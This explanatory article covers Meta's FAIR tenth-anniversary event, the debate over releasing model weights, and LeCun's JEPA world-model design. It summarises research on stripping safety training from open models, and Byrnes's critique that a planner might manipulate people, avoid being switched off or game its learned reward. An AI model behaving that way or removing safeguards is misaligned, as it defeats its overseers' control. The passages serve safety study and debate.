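# Meta's tenth-anniversary event for its FAIR research lab (2023): open research, advanced machine intelligence and AI risk

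## What happened at the event, and what was Meta celebrating?

In late 2023 Meta held a press event for the tenth anniversary of FAIR, its Fundamental AI Research lab. Joelle Pineau, who ran the lab, opened with the story of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where artificial intelligence began as a field. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, took part in a panel interview. FAIR's researchers showed four recent projects: Segment Anything, which outlines objects in images; Ego-Exo4D, a collection of videos of people performing skilled activities; Seamless, a family of speech translation models; and Audiobox, which generates voices and sounds. The guests were reporters from various outlets and one podcast host, who described the day in Sama's *4 tech quotes from Meta FAIR’s 10-year anniversary*. On 30 November Meta published an anniversary essay by Pineau and announced all the projects except Segment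 Anything, which had been out since April.

The lab dates from late 2013, when the company was still called Facebook and FAIR stood for Facebook AI Research. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, went to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to recruit for it, as Pineau recalled in Meta's *Celebrating 10 years of FAIR* (2023). LeCun, already well known for his research on neural networks, built the team with Zuckerberg, directed FAIR until 2018 and then stayed on as chief AI scientist. Pineau, a computer scientist at McGill University in Montreal, joined in 2017 and began directing the lab in 2023, according to Fortune (2025). By the anniversary, she ran FAIR, though LeCun was still its most famous voice. Both have since left. Pineau announced her departure in April 2025, and LeCun's followed that November, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Yann Lecun exits company*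 (2025).

Meta's posts went up exactly a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), a system that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what text comes next. During that year, the argument over AI's dangers spread from specialists to the public. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At the start of November, governments including those of the United States and China met at Bletchley Park in England and agreed that the most capable models might do catastrophic harm. OpenAI's board then dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. LeCun thought the fears about AI were misplaced, but some people who held them wanted limits on publishing powerful models.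 This was awkward for Meta, which published more of its models than its large American rivals did.

### What record survives

Most of what an outsider can now check about the event comes from that one podcast host. The host works for Sama, a data annotation company that supplies people to label images and other material for training AI. Sama therefore has a commercial interest in stories where human labelling matters, which is relevant to its account of Segment Anything. The host brought a microphone, so the long quotations from the researchers are probably close to what they said. The surrounding text is less careful. It says Segment Anything was released "last year", when it was the same year, and misspells one speaker's name.

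The host gave neither a date nor a place, and Pineau's essay doesn't mention a press event. But Wei-Ning Hsu, a research engineer, told the guests that a grant programme for Audiobox was about to open. Maginative's *Meta Launches Audiobox Demo Website and Announces Grant Program* reported that Meta announced the programme together with a public demo. The demo opened on 11 December, so the event must have taken place before then.

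No recording of the talks or the panel has turned up. Meta released a seven-minute anniversary film, and its technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, interviewed Pineau and LeCun for a company podcast, Boz To The Future's *The Future of AI Research*, but neither is a recording of the press event. In Sama's *10 Years of FAIR at Meta* (2023), an episode dated 12 December, the host also discussed the day with Sama's director of machine learning. The event is easy to confuse with a party in early 2025 for the tenth anniversary of FAIR's Paris office. LeCun spoke there too, and made much the same point that teenagers learn to drive quickly while cars still cannot drive themselves. The quotations in heise online's *Meta's head of AI* come from the Paris event.

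### The decade as Pineau told it

Pineau's essay follows two problems through the ten years, recognising objects and translating languages. Its account of object recognition starts outside Meta with AlexNet, the University of Toronto network whose success in 2012 set off the boom in deep learning. AlexNet labelled a whole picture. In 2015, Faster R-CNN drew a box around each object, fast enough for live use. In 2017, Mask R-CNN replaced the box with an outline exact to the pixel. In 2019, Panoptic Feature Pyramid Networks used a single network to outline separate objects and label uncountable things, such as sky or road. All of these worked from a fixed list of categories. In 2023, Segment Anything dropped the list and outlined whatever a user pointed at.

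It is a fair story about the field, though a little generous to FAIR, because Faster R-CNN came mostly out of Microsoft Research. Ross Girshick, who co-wrote that paper, later joined FAIR and helped lead Segment Anything, so Pineau was partly celebrating FAIR's success in hiring.

FAIR was among the first groups to train translation systems without matched pairs of sentences, using separate bodies of text in each language. It then built a model that translated among 100 languages without relying on English. Earlier systems usually translated Chinese to French, for example, through English, which lets errors pile up. No Language Left Behind followed in 2022 and covered 200 languages in one model. Meta reported an average gain of 44 per cent over the previous best systems and used the techniques on Facebook, Instagram and Wikipedia. Meta had built the test set itself, but published it with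 the models so others could repeat the measurement. Most recently, Pineau wrote, the lab had extended speech recognition and generation to more than 1,000 languages.

FAIR then released Llama, an LLM, in early 2023. Meta's *A Decade of Advancing the State-of-the-Art in AI Through Open Research* described its successor, Llama 2, as free for research and commercial use, and by then the whole company had taken up the strategy. Pineau conceded that hundreds of ideas had failed for every breakthrough, but named none of them. Pineau also left out Galactica, a language model for scientific writing that Meta took offline in November 2022 after three days of racist and inaccurate output, and, more surprisingly, PyTorch, the programming framework that the company made public in 2017 and that much of the field came to use. Bosworth did credit PyTorch in Meta's *Celebrating 10 Years of AI Innovation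 + the Future of AR/VR*.

### What the researchers showed

Nikhila Ravi, a research engineering manager, presented Segment Anything. Segmenting an image means marking exactly which pixels belong to an object, and the result is called a "mask". Training a network to do this takes a great many masks, which people don't post online the way they post text and photographs. Ravi's team therefore used a loop in which the model helped people label images and then learned from the labels.

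*Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) describes three stages of collecting object outlines, or masks. In the first, professional annotators clicked on objects, the model proposed masks, and the annotators corrected them. The team retrained the model six times during this stage, which produced 4.3 million masks, and the average time per mask fell from 34 seconds to 14. In the second stage, the model filled in the objects it was confident about and the annotators added what it had missed, for another 5.9 million masks. These objects were harder, and the time per mask went back up to 34 seconds. The third stage was fully automatic. The team gave the model a grid of 32 by 32 points on each of 11 million images, kept the masks that were confident and stable, and ended with 1.1 billion.

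The dataset that Meta released comes entirely from that last, automatic stage. Sama's account describes human annotators working with the model but leaves out the point at which the model began working without them. The annotators made under one per cent as many masks as the model later made alone, but the automatic stage would not have been possible without their work.

Ravi's second point was that the loop only works if the model responds as fast as the user clicks. A large, slow network, the encoder, runs once per image and turns it into a numerical summary. For each click or box, a much smaller network, the decoder, combines that summary with the user's input and produces a mask in about 50 milliseconds, on an ordinary processor in a web browser. A click can also be ambiguous, since a point on a shirt might mean the shirt or the person wearing it, so the model produces three masks, each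 with a confidence score. Only the best of the three counts towards the error during training, because otherwise the model would learn to blend the possible answers into one. Ravi's group has since added video and then text prompts such as "yellow school bus", as Latent Space's *SAM 3* (2025) recounts.

Ego-Exo4D supplies another kind of data that the internet lacks. Someone wearing camera glasses repairs a bicycle, cooks or dances while four or five cameras on tripods film the same scene. The glasses record the wearer's hands and where the wearer is looking, and the other cameras record the whole body and the surroundings. This is meant to let a system relate the two views, much as a person does when watching a teacher and working out what to do with their own hands. In commentary on the recordings, 52 specialists, many of them coaches and teachers, also explained what each performer was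 doing well or badly.

Meta's *Introducing Ego-Exo4D* (2023) announced more than 1,400 hours of video from over 800 participants, after two years' work with 15 university partners. The version released the following April was somewhat smaller, with 1,286 hours and 740 participants (Grauman, Westbury and colleagues, *Ego-Exo4D*, 2023). Both hour totals include footage from every camera. Only 221 hours of the released version are first-person video, so it holds roughly 221 hours of activity, filmed from five or six angles at once. By the team's comparison, it is still far larger than earlier collections that pair first-person and third-person video.

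Guests at the event could try a related demo. The host put on a Quest 3, Meta's mixed-reality headset, and made a mocktail while the software tracked the host's hands, identified the current step of the recipe and showed the next instruction. Meta's *Introducing a new way to learn with Ego How-To* presents a similar concept. It is unclear whether the demo's software was trained on any of the Ego-Exo4D recordings. The host also connected the project to LeCun's panel remarks about how people learn without language, but admitted that LeCun had not made the connection.

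Like human interpreters, Seamless had to decide when to start talking. Juan Pino, a research engineer, gave the example of a German sentence in which the system has to hear the third word before it can begin the English translation. Waiting for the whole sentence stalls the conversation, but starting too early means guessing. A fixed rule, such as always staying three words behind, works for some language pairs but not others, so Seamless learns its rule from data. After each bit of incoming speech, the model computes the probability that it has heard enough to produce the next bit of translation, and it keeps listening until that probability is high enough to start translating.

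Training such a rule is awkward, because a yes-or-no choice can't be improved by small adjustments. The way around it is to train on the probabilities of all the possible starting points. Suppose the model puts the chance of starting at 0.1 after the first word, 0.2 after the second and 0.9 after the third. The chance that it starts exactly at the third word is then

(1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.2) × 0.9 ≈ 0.65,

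and this number changes smoothly as training nudges the three probabilities. *Monotonic Multihead Attention* (2019) brought this family of methods to the Transformer, the network design that LLMs use. Seamless relies on a later version, the subject of *Efficient Monotonic Multihead Attention* (2023), which lets engineers start from a model that already translates whole sentences well and then teach it to do so on the fly.

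The delay is around two seconds, according to Meta's *Introducing a suite of AI language translation models that preserve expression* (2023). Anna Sun, a Meta engineer quoted in MultiLingual's *Meta Expands “Seamless” Translation Tech With New AI Models*, called that comparable to the average for simultaneous interpreters. The streaming model takes in speech in nearly 100 languages and can speak 36. A related model, SeamlessExpressive, preserves the speaker's tone, pace and pauses, but only between English and five other languages. For *Seamless*, Barrault, Chung and colleagues (2023) interviewed 34 Mandarin- and Spanish-speaking immigrants in the United States, and 29 of them wanted a translator to keep the character of their voice. One interviewee worried that sarcasm would get lost. The guests at the event tried a tool that returned a video of them speaking another language, with their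 mouth movements altered to match. Willison (2023), in *Seamless Communication*, described a similar public demo on 1 December and thought it particularly worth trying.

Audiobox, the last of the four, generates speech and sound effects from a written description, a sample recording or both. A user can ask for "a running river and birds chirping", or supply a voice sample and describe the setting. Hsu's team made the speaker in a clean studio recording sound as if they were in a cathedral. Because recordings with good written descriptions are scarce, the researchers first train Audiobox on large amounts of unlabelled audio, blanking out part of a recording and training the model to fill the gap from the surrounding sound. Audiobox generates sound by flow matching, which starts with random noise and shifts it step by step towards a plausible recording. The public demo has since closed, according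 to Meta's *Audiobox* (2023). Meta offered Audiobox itself only to selected researchers, although anyone could download the Seamless models.

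## Why did the speakers defend open research, and did Meta keep to it?

Around the anniversary, Meta's executives gave several reasons for open research. Some support publishing papers, while others support giving away the trained parameters, or weights, of a large model, which is riskier. Bloomberg News' *Meta Says There’s Been No Downside to Sharing Its AI Technology* (2023) covered an event for FAIR on Thursday 30 November, almost certainly the one the podcast host attended, and quoted LeCun and Mike Schroepfer, Meta's former technology chief.

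### The arguments for openness

In the anniversary essay for Meta, Pineau wrote that aiming to share work helps the lab set high standards of quality and responsibility. On this view, researchers check their work more carefully when they know outsiders will run it, and the outsiders then find what the researchers missed. Outsiders immediately found the faults in Galactica, the science model Meta withdrew, but the prospect of outside scrutiny had not led Meta to find them first.

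Bosworth defended open research by telling Meta that publishing most of FAIR's work "accelerates progress for everyone". PyTorch, Meta's framework, is the best example. Because so many researchers wrote their programs in it, Meta could use their work without rewriting it first, and so could its competitors.

LeCun defended open research on commercial grounds at the event: "There is really no commercial downside to also making it available to other people." Bloomberg News reported that Meta planned to keep its language models free and profit from products built on them, while thousands of outside developers improved the models. LeCun said that a company working in secret would fall behind. Forbes published an interview with him on the day of the event. Best of AI's summary of the interview, *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun On His Open Source Mission* (2023), notes that open-source research was contentious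 in the industry.

Some at Meta put it less strongly. A month earlier, Pineau had told The Verge, in an interview copied in TechYes' *Meta generative ai models open source* (2023), that Meta had to balance the benefits of sharing against possible costs to its business. Zuckerberg had told investors that Meta would charge some large companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon, for using its models. At the event, Schroepfer said everyone seemed to be "closing down as it becomes competitively important". LeCun's argument holds only while a company has little to lose by giving its models away. Meta had less to lose than OpenAI, which sold access to its models, but that could change.

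The last argument is political. LeCun made it most bluntly a few months later on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), where he called the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else". He expects people to get most of their information through AI assistants, and every assistant, like every newspaper, has biases. A healthy society would therefore need many assistants. Since few organisations can afford to train a large model from scratch, the rest need one they can download and adapt. This argument doesn't depend on Meta's profits, and it requires companies to release models as well as publish papers. Its weakness is that everyone who builds on a company's free model still depends on that company to release the next one.

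### How open was "open"?

A company can publish a model's paper, code, training data or weights and hold back the rest. The paper explains the method. The code lets others repeat it if they have the data and enough computers. With the data, they can train their own models and look for errors or bias in the data itself. With the weights, they can run and alter the finished model without paying to train it.

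The projects at the event were open to different degrees. Meta released Segment Anything's code and weights under a permissive licence but restricted its images and masks to research use. Researchers had to sign an agreement to get the Ego-Exo4D videos. The licence on the main Seamless models ruled out commercial use.

Even at the anniversary event, Meta did not treat every model as safe to release openly. Audiobox, which can imitate a voice, was the most closed. Beyond a paper and a demo, Meta offered it only to researchers and institutions with a record in speech research. Meta had been stricter that June with Audiobox's predecessor, Voicebox, withholding both the model and the code and citing the risk of misuse. The Audiobox demo marked its output with an inaudible signal and made users who wanted to add a voice read out a changing prompt, so that they couldn't simply upload a recording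 of somebody else. Someone with the model's weights could have skipped both precautions.

Llama 2, the language model Meta had released that July, was much more open, but its licence required companies with more than 700 million users to get separate permission and barred everyone from using the model to train competing ones. TechYes reports that researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands called Meta's use of "open source" misleading. Open-source licences normally allow anyone to use the software for any purpose, so "open-weight" is the more accurate term for Llama 2.

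### The case against releasing weights

A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for abuse, block users, and fix or withdraw the model, but it loses that control over copies on other people's machines. Meta had learned this with the first Llama, which it released in February 2023 only to approved researchers. Within about a week someone had posted the weights online, and Meta's takedown requests could not get the copies back.

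Safeguards inside the model are also easy to remove. Late in its training, a language model learns to refuse dangerous requests, and a little further training can undo this. A month before the anniversary, *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) described removing the safeguards from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200 without damaging its general abilities.

The remaining safeguard is the licence, which forbids harmful uses. An expert told GZERO Media that Meta can enforce it only by threatening to sue. That might deter Google or TikTok, but it is unlikely to deter a criminal or a hostile state. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's military had built an intelligence tool on an early Llama model, although Meta's terms prohibited military use. Meta called the use unauthorised but could do little else.

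Google and OpenAI cited the risk of misuse, including disinformation and hate speech, as a reason for their secrecy, according to a New York Times report carried by NZ Herald. Secrecy also protected their business, so their caution is weak evidence about how great the danger is.

Defenders of open release reply that a model's danger should be measured against what people can already do. They argue that withholding a model protects nobody if a web search would turn up the same information. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls the danger a model adds its "marginal risk". It found that most studies of misuse had not measured this risk, which left both sides with too little evidence.

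OpenAI tried to measure this risk in 2025, before releasing its own open-weight model, gpt-oss. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker by training gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking. The biology training used web browsing and tasks related to creating a threat, and the hacking training used hacking challenges. Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "high" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open models, it might have slightly increased what was possible in biology.

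This is a better test than checking whether a model refuses harmful requests, because it assumes that the safeguards will fail. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and o3 is an imperfect comparison because OpenAI can monitor o3's users. Marginal risk also has a deeper problem. Each release adds to what people can already do, so many small increases in risk could each pass the test and still add up to a dangerous one.

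In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested whether safeguards could survive a model's release if dangerous knowledge was left out of its training. They filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, had rarely survived more than a few dozen steps of hostile retraining. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of text that had been removed, and they were no worse at unrelated tasks. However, they could still use dangerous information given to them, for instance through a search tool.

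The Chinese company Moonshot has since tried something similar on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released in November 2026. It removed cyberattack material from the model's training. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous Kimi had scored 33 per cent, so the filtering removed far less hacking skill than general progress between the two models had added. Attacking software requires much the same knowledge as writing it, so hacking skills may be harder to filter out than biology knowledge.

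The objection to open release looks right about how harm can happen, since nobody can recall released weights and most safeguards can be removed cheaply. How much harm a release does depends on how capable the model is. In 2023 LeCun could reasonably say that Llama 2 added little to what people could already do, but that defence gets weaker as models improve.

### What Meta did next

Meta almost didn't release Llama 2 as an open model. In 2026 LeCun told an audience at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, that Meta's leaders had debated the question every week. He said that he and Bosworth argued vehemently for release, until Zuckerberg announced that Meta would do it and told the others to work out how. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports this account, which comes from someone on the winning side.

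For two years Zuckerberg stuck to that decision and defended it in public. In July 2024 he wrote that open models would be safer than closed ones because more people could examine them. But in July 2025 he wrote in a short essay, *Personal Superintelligence*, that AI smarter than people would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

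By then Meta's AI work had changed a great deal. Pineau had left, writing in a post that it was time to "create space for others to pursue the work", as Fortune reported. heise online's *Head of AI research leaves Meta* described her reason as not entirely clear, and nothing in her post links her departure to a dispute over openness. Some insiders gave Goldman (2025) the harsher view of the lab quoted in the title *Meta’s AI research lab is ‘dying a slow death,’ some insiders say*, while Meta described the lab's situation as "a new beginning".

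In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, which disappointed Zuckerberg. In June Meta bought 49 per cent of the data-labelling company Scale AI for about $14 billion, hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and put him in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which included FAIR. In an August memo, described in TechYes' *Meta ai superintelligence lab departures scale zuckerberg memo*, Wang split the division into four teams, including FAIR and TBD Lab, a small group that would train the largest models. FAIR was now supposed to feed its work more directly into those models, according to BTW Media. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs across the division, including some at FAIR.

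This was a change of purpose, because Pineau had written in her anniversary essay that the freedom to do exploratory research was the most important thing FAIR had. But the shift had begun before she wrote it. Bloomberg News noted at the time that the lab, with more than 400 researchers, had been looking harder for uses in Meta's products.

LeCun left to start his own company, a plan Fortune (2025) had reported in advance. The company, AMI Labs, works on the kind of AI he thinks should replace LLMs. At VivaTech he said he left because TBD Lab's short-term goals had taken over FAIR and because there was talk inside Meta of restricting publications. LeCun now runs a rival company and has an interest in telling it this way, though he insisted that there was no bitterness. If he is right about publications, Meta was reconsidering even the mildest kind of openness, which creates none of the dangers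 described above.

Meta's next family of models, Muse, was closed when it launched in April 2026. The company partly returned to open releases on 10 August, when it released Muse Glimmer under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows almost any use. Glimmer is a 30-billion-parameter model small enough for a personal computer, and Meta had trained it to imitate the larger, closed Muse Spark. Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay the same day, according to Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’* (2026). He repeated LeCun's old argument that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and added a newer one, that the United States needed open models to compete with China's. He also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then Meta's most advanced model on the market.

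Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters, with 42 billion active at a time, and advertises that people can run it at home. Doing so takes two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, with about a terabyte of memory between them. Many developers can use the model for free, but the licence limits commercial use. Meta wrote that it had given the model extra safety training because the weights would be public, and that the model met its thresholds for release. But the announcement describes training added at the end, the type of safeguard that *Deep Ignorance* found easiest to remove.

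By then Meta had recently launched a better model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. Wang explained that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). In 2023 Meta had given away the strongest language model it had announced, whereas now it gives away its second best. That is still more than most of its large American rivals release, and it may well be a sensible compromise, but it isn't the policy LeCun defended at the anniversary.

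Kitson also points to a legal motive, because the European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork. The exemption covers only models that are truly open source and pose no systemic risk. Glimmer should qualify because of its licence, but it is doubtful whether Muse Spark Open does, given its commercial limits.

The "US" in Meta's title matters because the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese. Kimi K3.1 Pro led them in early December 2026, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The leading closed models come from American companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept their best models secret and stayed ahead, while Meta shared its own and slipped, which is hard to reconcile with LeCun's prediction that firms working in secret would fall behind. Openness probably didn't cause Meta's slip.

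FAIR survives as one of the division's four teams. Rob Fergus, who helped found the lab, succeeded Pineau as its head. In June 2026, *Meta's new AI research chief says agents are next big real-world milestone* (Chow, 2026) introduced Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, as Meta's new vice president for AI research. Pineau had held the same title, but it is unclear whether the job still includes running FAIR.

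LeCun now promotes open research outside Meta through Project Tapestry, which is backed by the AI Alliance, a group that Meta and IBM launched five days after the anniversary. Tapestry uses federated learning, in which each participant trains a shared model on its own data and passes on only the resulting changes to the model. A country could then contribute its language and culture without handing over its archives, and no single company would own the result. This would address a weakness in the case for Llama, which left everyone dependent on Meta's goodwill. Asked at VivaTech when it would happen, LeCun said "It's happening now" and, French Tech Journal reports, pointed to national models from Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and India. Those models show that countries want open models of their own, but they are separate projects, and it is still unclear whether many institutions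 can train one leading model together.

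## What is advanced machine intelligence, and how is it supposed to work?

In the anniversary essay for Meta, Pineau predicted that AI would increasingly use world models to reason and plan, and that this would overcome some limits of the AI of 2023. A world model is a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to the system's own actions. Pineau did not name this kind of AI, which LeCun calls advanced machine intelligence, or AMI. No recording of the panel is available to confirm that he used the name at the event.

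LeCun was certainly using the term "advanced machine intelligence" (AMI) eight weeks later, in a lecture at the University of Washington. His slides, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), set four requirements for AMI. The system must learn world models from sensory input such as video, keep a lasting memory, plan actions to meet an objective, and be controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". LeCun avoids the more common term "artificial general intelligence" because he thinks no intelligence is general. He wrote that even humans can do only a tiny subset of all tasks.

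The design predates the name "advanced machine intelligence". In slides from July 2023, LeCun (2023) called it "Objective-Driven AI". Both sets of slides refer to his position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), in which he wrote that almost all the ideas were other people's and that he was proposing a way to assemble them.

### How the parts fit together

In LeCun's design, a robot that carries medicines around a hospital would use a perception module to turn camera images into a compact description of the current state, keeping what matters for the delivery. The actor, the module that plans, proposes a series of movements. The world model predicts the state that would follow each movement, and the cost module scores each predicted state, giving worse states higher scores. The actor then adjusts the movements to lower the total score, and may repeat this process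 many times. Once it has a good plan, the robot makes only the first movement or two, looks again and replans. A short-term memory stores the states and their costs.

All the modules are differentiable, so the actor can calculate how a small change in a movement would change the total cost, and therefore which way to adjust the movement. Control engineers have used predictive models this way since the 1950s, under the name model-predictive control. In LeCun's version, however, the machine learns the world model and part of the cost from data.

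The other part, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired and never changes. Meta's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* lists damage to the agent and breaches of hard-coded rules as examples. The learned part, the critic, estimates future intrinsic cost so that the planner doesn't have to simulate everything that follows. Another module, the configurator, prepares the others for the task at hand and sets the weight of each cost.

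Planning every small movement of a long task this way would be infeasible, so LeCun proposes several layers of world model, with the higher ones predicting further ahead in less detail. His example is a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. The top layer plans to get to the airport and catch a plane. The layer below takes getting to the airport as its goal and plans to go down to the street and find a taxi, and so on. In January 2024 this kind of planning was still limited to toy problems.

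Planning is also slow. The 2022 paper therefore adds a fast mode, in which a separate network picks an action directly from the current state, without using the world model or the costs. It learns by copying the planner's choices, much as a driver learns to change gear without thinking.

### Predicting a summary of the future

LeCun thought that designing and training the world model was arguably the main obstacle to progress in AI for decades to come. The obvious method is to show a network some video and have it predict the next frames. But nobody can predict the ripples on a pond or every leaf of a tree in the wind, and a network that has to try will waste effort on them. The joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts a summary instead. An encoder turns the present observation x into a list of numbers, Enc(x), and turns the later observation y into another list, Enc(y).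 A predictor takes Enc(x) and the action a, and tries to produce Enc(y). The training loss is the distance between the predicted summary and the actual one:

L = ‖Pred(Enc(x), a) − Enc(y)‖²

The encoder can drop the ripples and the leaves, since the summary is easier to predict without them.

The easiest summary to predict is one that contains no information about the image. If the encoder returns zeros for every image, the predictor only has to output zeros, and the loss is zero even though the network has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse, and much of the work in training a JEPA goes into preventing it.

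One remedy is to add a penalty to the loss. VICReg, the method LeCun favoured in 2022, penalises any number in the summary that barely varies across a batch of examples, which rules out the constant encoder. It also penalises numbers that rise and fall together, because the encoder could otherwise fill the summary with copies of a single fact. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) uses a newer penalty, SIGReg, for the same purpose.

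The other common remedy is to compute Enc(y) with a second encoder that isn't trained directly and whose weights are a slow-moving average of the first one's. A constant encoder would still get a perfect score, but in practice training seldom produces one. Collapse hasn't gone away entirely. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review of world-model research, mentions a form that appears only once a trained model is in use.

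The predictor also has to handle more than one possible future. A car approaching a fork, for example, may turn left or right. LeCun therefore gives the predictor an extra input that represents what can't be known in advance. Varying this input produces a set of possible futures for the planner to consider. If the input carries too much information, the predictor can copy the answer from it, so training has to limit that information. This part of the design has lagged behind, and according to *From Generation to Simulation*, a probabilistic version of JEPA has so far worked only in theory and in toy experiments.

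### Are guardrails safe "by design"?

On the 2024 slides LeCun divides the costs into a task objective, which measures the distance from the goal, and guardrail objectives, fixed costs for anything unsafe. The planner looks for the series of actions, a*, with the lowest total:

a* = argmin Σₜ [C_task(ŝₜ) + C_guard(ŝₜ)]

Here ŝₜ is the state that the world model predicts after t steps, and "argmin" picks out the actions that make the sum smallest.

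Suppose the hospital robot can take two routes. Route A is shorter and has a task cost of 4, but it goes along a corridor where a patient is learning to walk again, so the guardrail adds 10 for the risk of a collision. Route B has a task cost of 6 and no penalty. The planner compares the totals, 14 and 6, and chooses B. Now suppose the world model fails to predict that the patient will be there. The guardrail still works as written, but it scores only predicted states, so it adds no penalty. Route A's total is then 4, and the planner chooses it.

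LeCun has a point about fine-tuning, since a cleverly worded request can get round a chatbot's trained refusals. A guardrail cost enters into every plan, however the request is worded. But LeCun also wrote on the slides that guardrails can make these systems "safe by construction". For the robot, that would require a world model that never misses a serious hazard and a penalty large enough to outweigh a dangerous route's advantages. With a penalty of only 1, the planner would still choose route A, at a total cost of 5, even though it had foreseen the patient.

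Searching through many plans makes the problem worse. A planner that compares thousands of them will tend to pick ones whose dangers the world model has missed, because those plans score better. The unsolved problems listed in LeCun's slides include planning with inaccurate world models and preventing bad plans where the model is uncertain. *GURU* (2026), a design for automating critical engineering work, would use a JEPA world model in orbit or in a reactor only with added formal checks and a gate that can block actions when a situation is too unlike the training data.

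JEPA's encoder tends to discard whatever is hard to predict, which may include an unsteady patient's next step. A guardrail can't penalise anything the encoder leaves out of its summary. In his paper, LeCun suggests also training the network to predict certain important variables so that the summary keeps them, but someone has to think of those variables in advance.

Two details of the 2022 paper weaken the claim further. The hard-wired costs can't change, but the configurator sets their weights, and a guardrail with a weight of zero does nothing. In the fast mode, the robot acts without evaluating the costs, so its safety depends on how well a network has learned to copy the planner, much as a fine-tuned chatbot's safety depends on its training. Engineers could address these problems by locking the cost weights and checking fast actions against the costs. Guardrails would be harder to reconcile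 with LeCun's wish for open models, since anyone with the code could delete the guardrail term without retraining the model.

### Who decides what the costs are?

Even with a perfect world model, the system would still need the right cost functions. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023) argued that nobody knows how to write them. Steven Byrnes works full-time on this question for AI modelled on the brain, and he raises the objection even though he shares many of LeCun's assumptions about what advanced AI will look like.

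LeCun's paper suggests hunger, pain and curiosity as possible intrinsic costs. For a robot, hunger might mean a low battery. If a capable planner predicts that people may not recharge it, it has a reason to get around them, perhaps by manipulating them or finding a charger it can use without permission. Byrnes argued that removing hunger from the list doesn't help much, because almost any goal, even designing a better solar cell, is easier to reach with more power and impossible to reach once somebody has switched the machine off.

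The paper also suggests costs that encourage kindness, such as a low cost when people nearby are joyful. Byrnes tried to work out how an engineer would build such a cost. People might label video frames by how happy the humans in them look, and a network would learn to give the same scores. The engineer would then freeze that network inside the cost module. A planner could get excellent scores by strapping people into beds and giving them endless morphine, while they thanked it over and over. It could also make films with odd textures that fool the network. Either way, it would be searching for situations unlike any the labellers saw, where trained networks are least reliable. The critic is also a trained network and has the same weakness.

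One reader objected that the cost module would receive the world model's summary rather than raw video. Byrnes answered that this might ease one problem but would create others. People would have to label summaries they can't read, and the summaries would keep changing as the world model learned, while LeCun requires the intrinsic cost to stay the same.

Byrnes allows that the problem may be soluble. Humans are sometimes kind, so some set of drives can evidently produce kindness, though perhaps only with a human body and upbringing. But he thinks the rest of the research programme should stop until someone has solved the problem. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply by another participant in the discussion, proposed changes to the design, including an "altruism controller". According to the reply, the result would not be provably safe, but neither are the usual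 ways of training LLMs.

Byrnes urged LeCun to say whether he thought the problem was worth working on, but no direct reply has turned up. In his 2024 slides, LeCun addressed alignment more generally, proposing to solve it through "trial and error and testing in sand-boxed systems". He added that people already know how to design objectives for superhuman entities, because they do so when they make laws. Sandbox tests would catch many mistakes, but they are weakest against the failures Byrnes describes, which appear in situations the testers never imagined. The comparison with lawmaking may even support Byrnes's argument, since companies are good at finding loopholes.

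### What the systems can do so far

I-JEPA, the 2023 version for still images, learned by predicting summaries of hidden parts of a picture. According to LeCun's slides, it trained quickly and beat networks trained to reconstruct the missing pixels. I-JEPA didn't represent actions, so it couldn't plan.

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) extended planning to real robots. The researchers trained an encoder of up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video, hiding patches of each clip and training the model to predict summaries of them. In a test of anticipating what people would do next in kitchen videos, the encoder did 44 per cent better than the previous best system. The researchers then froze it and trained a smaller predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of robot video, together with the robots' movements. To plan, the system is given a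 picture of the goal and searches for movements whose predicted result is closest to it.

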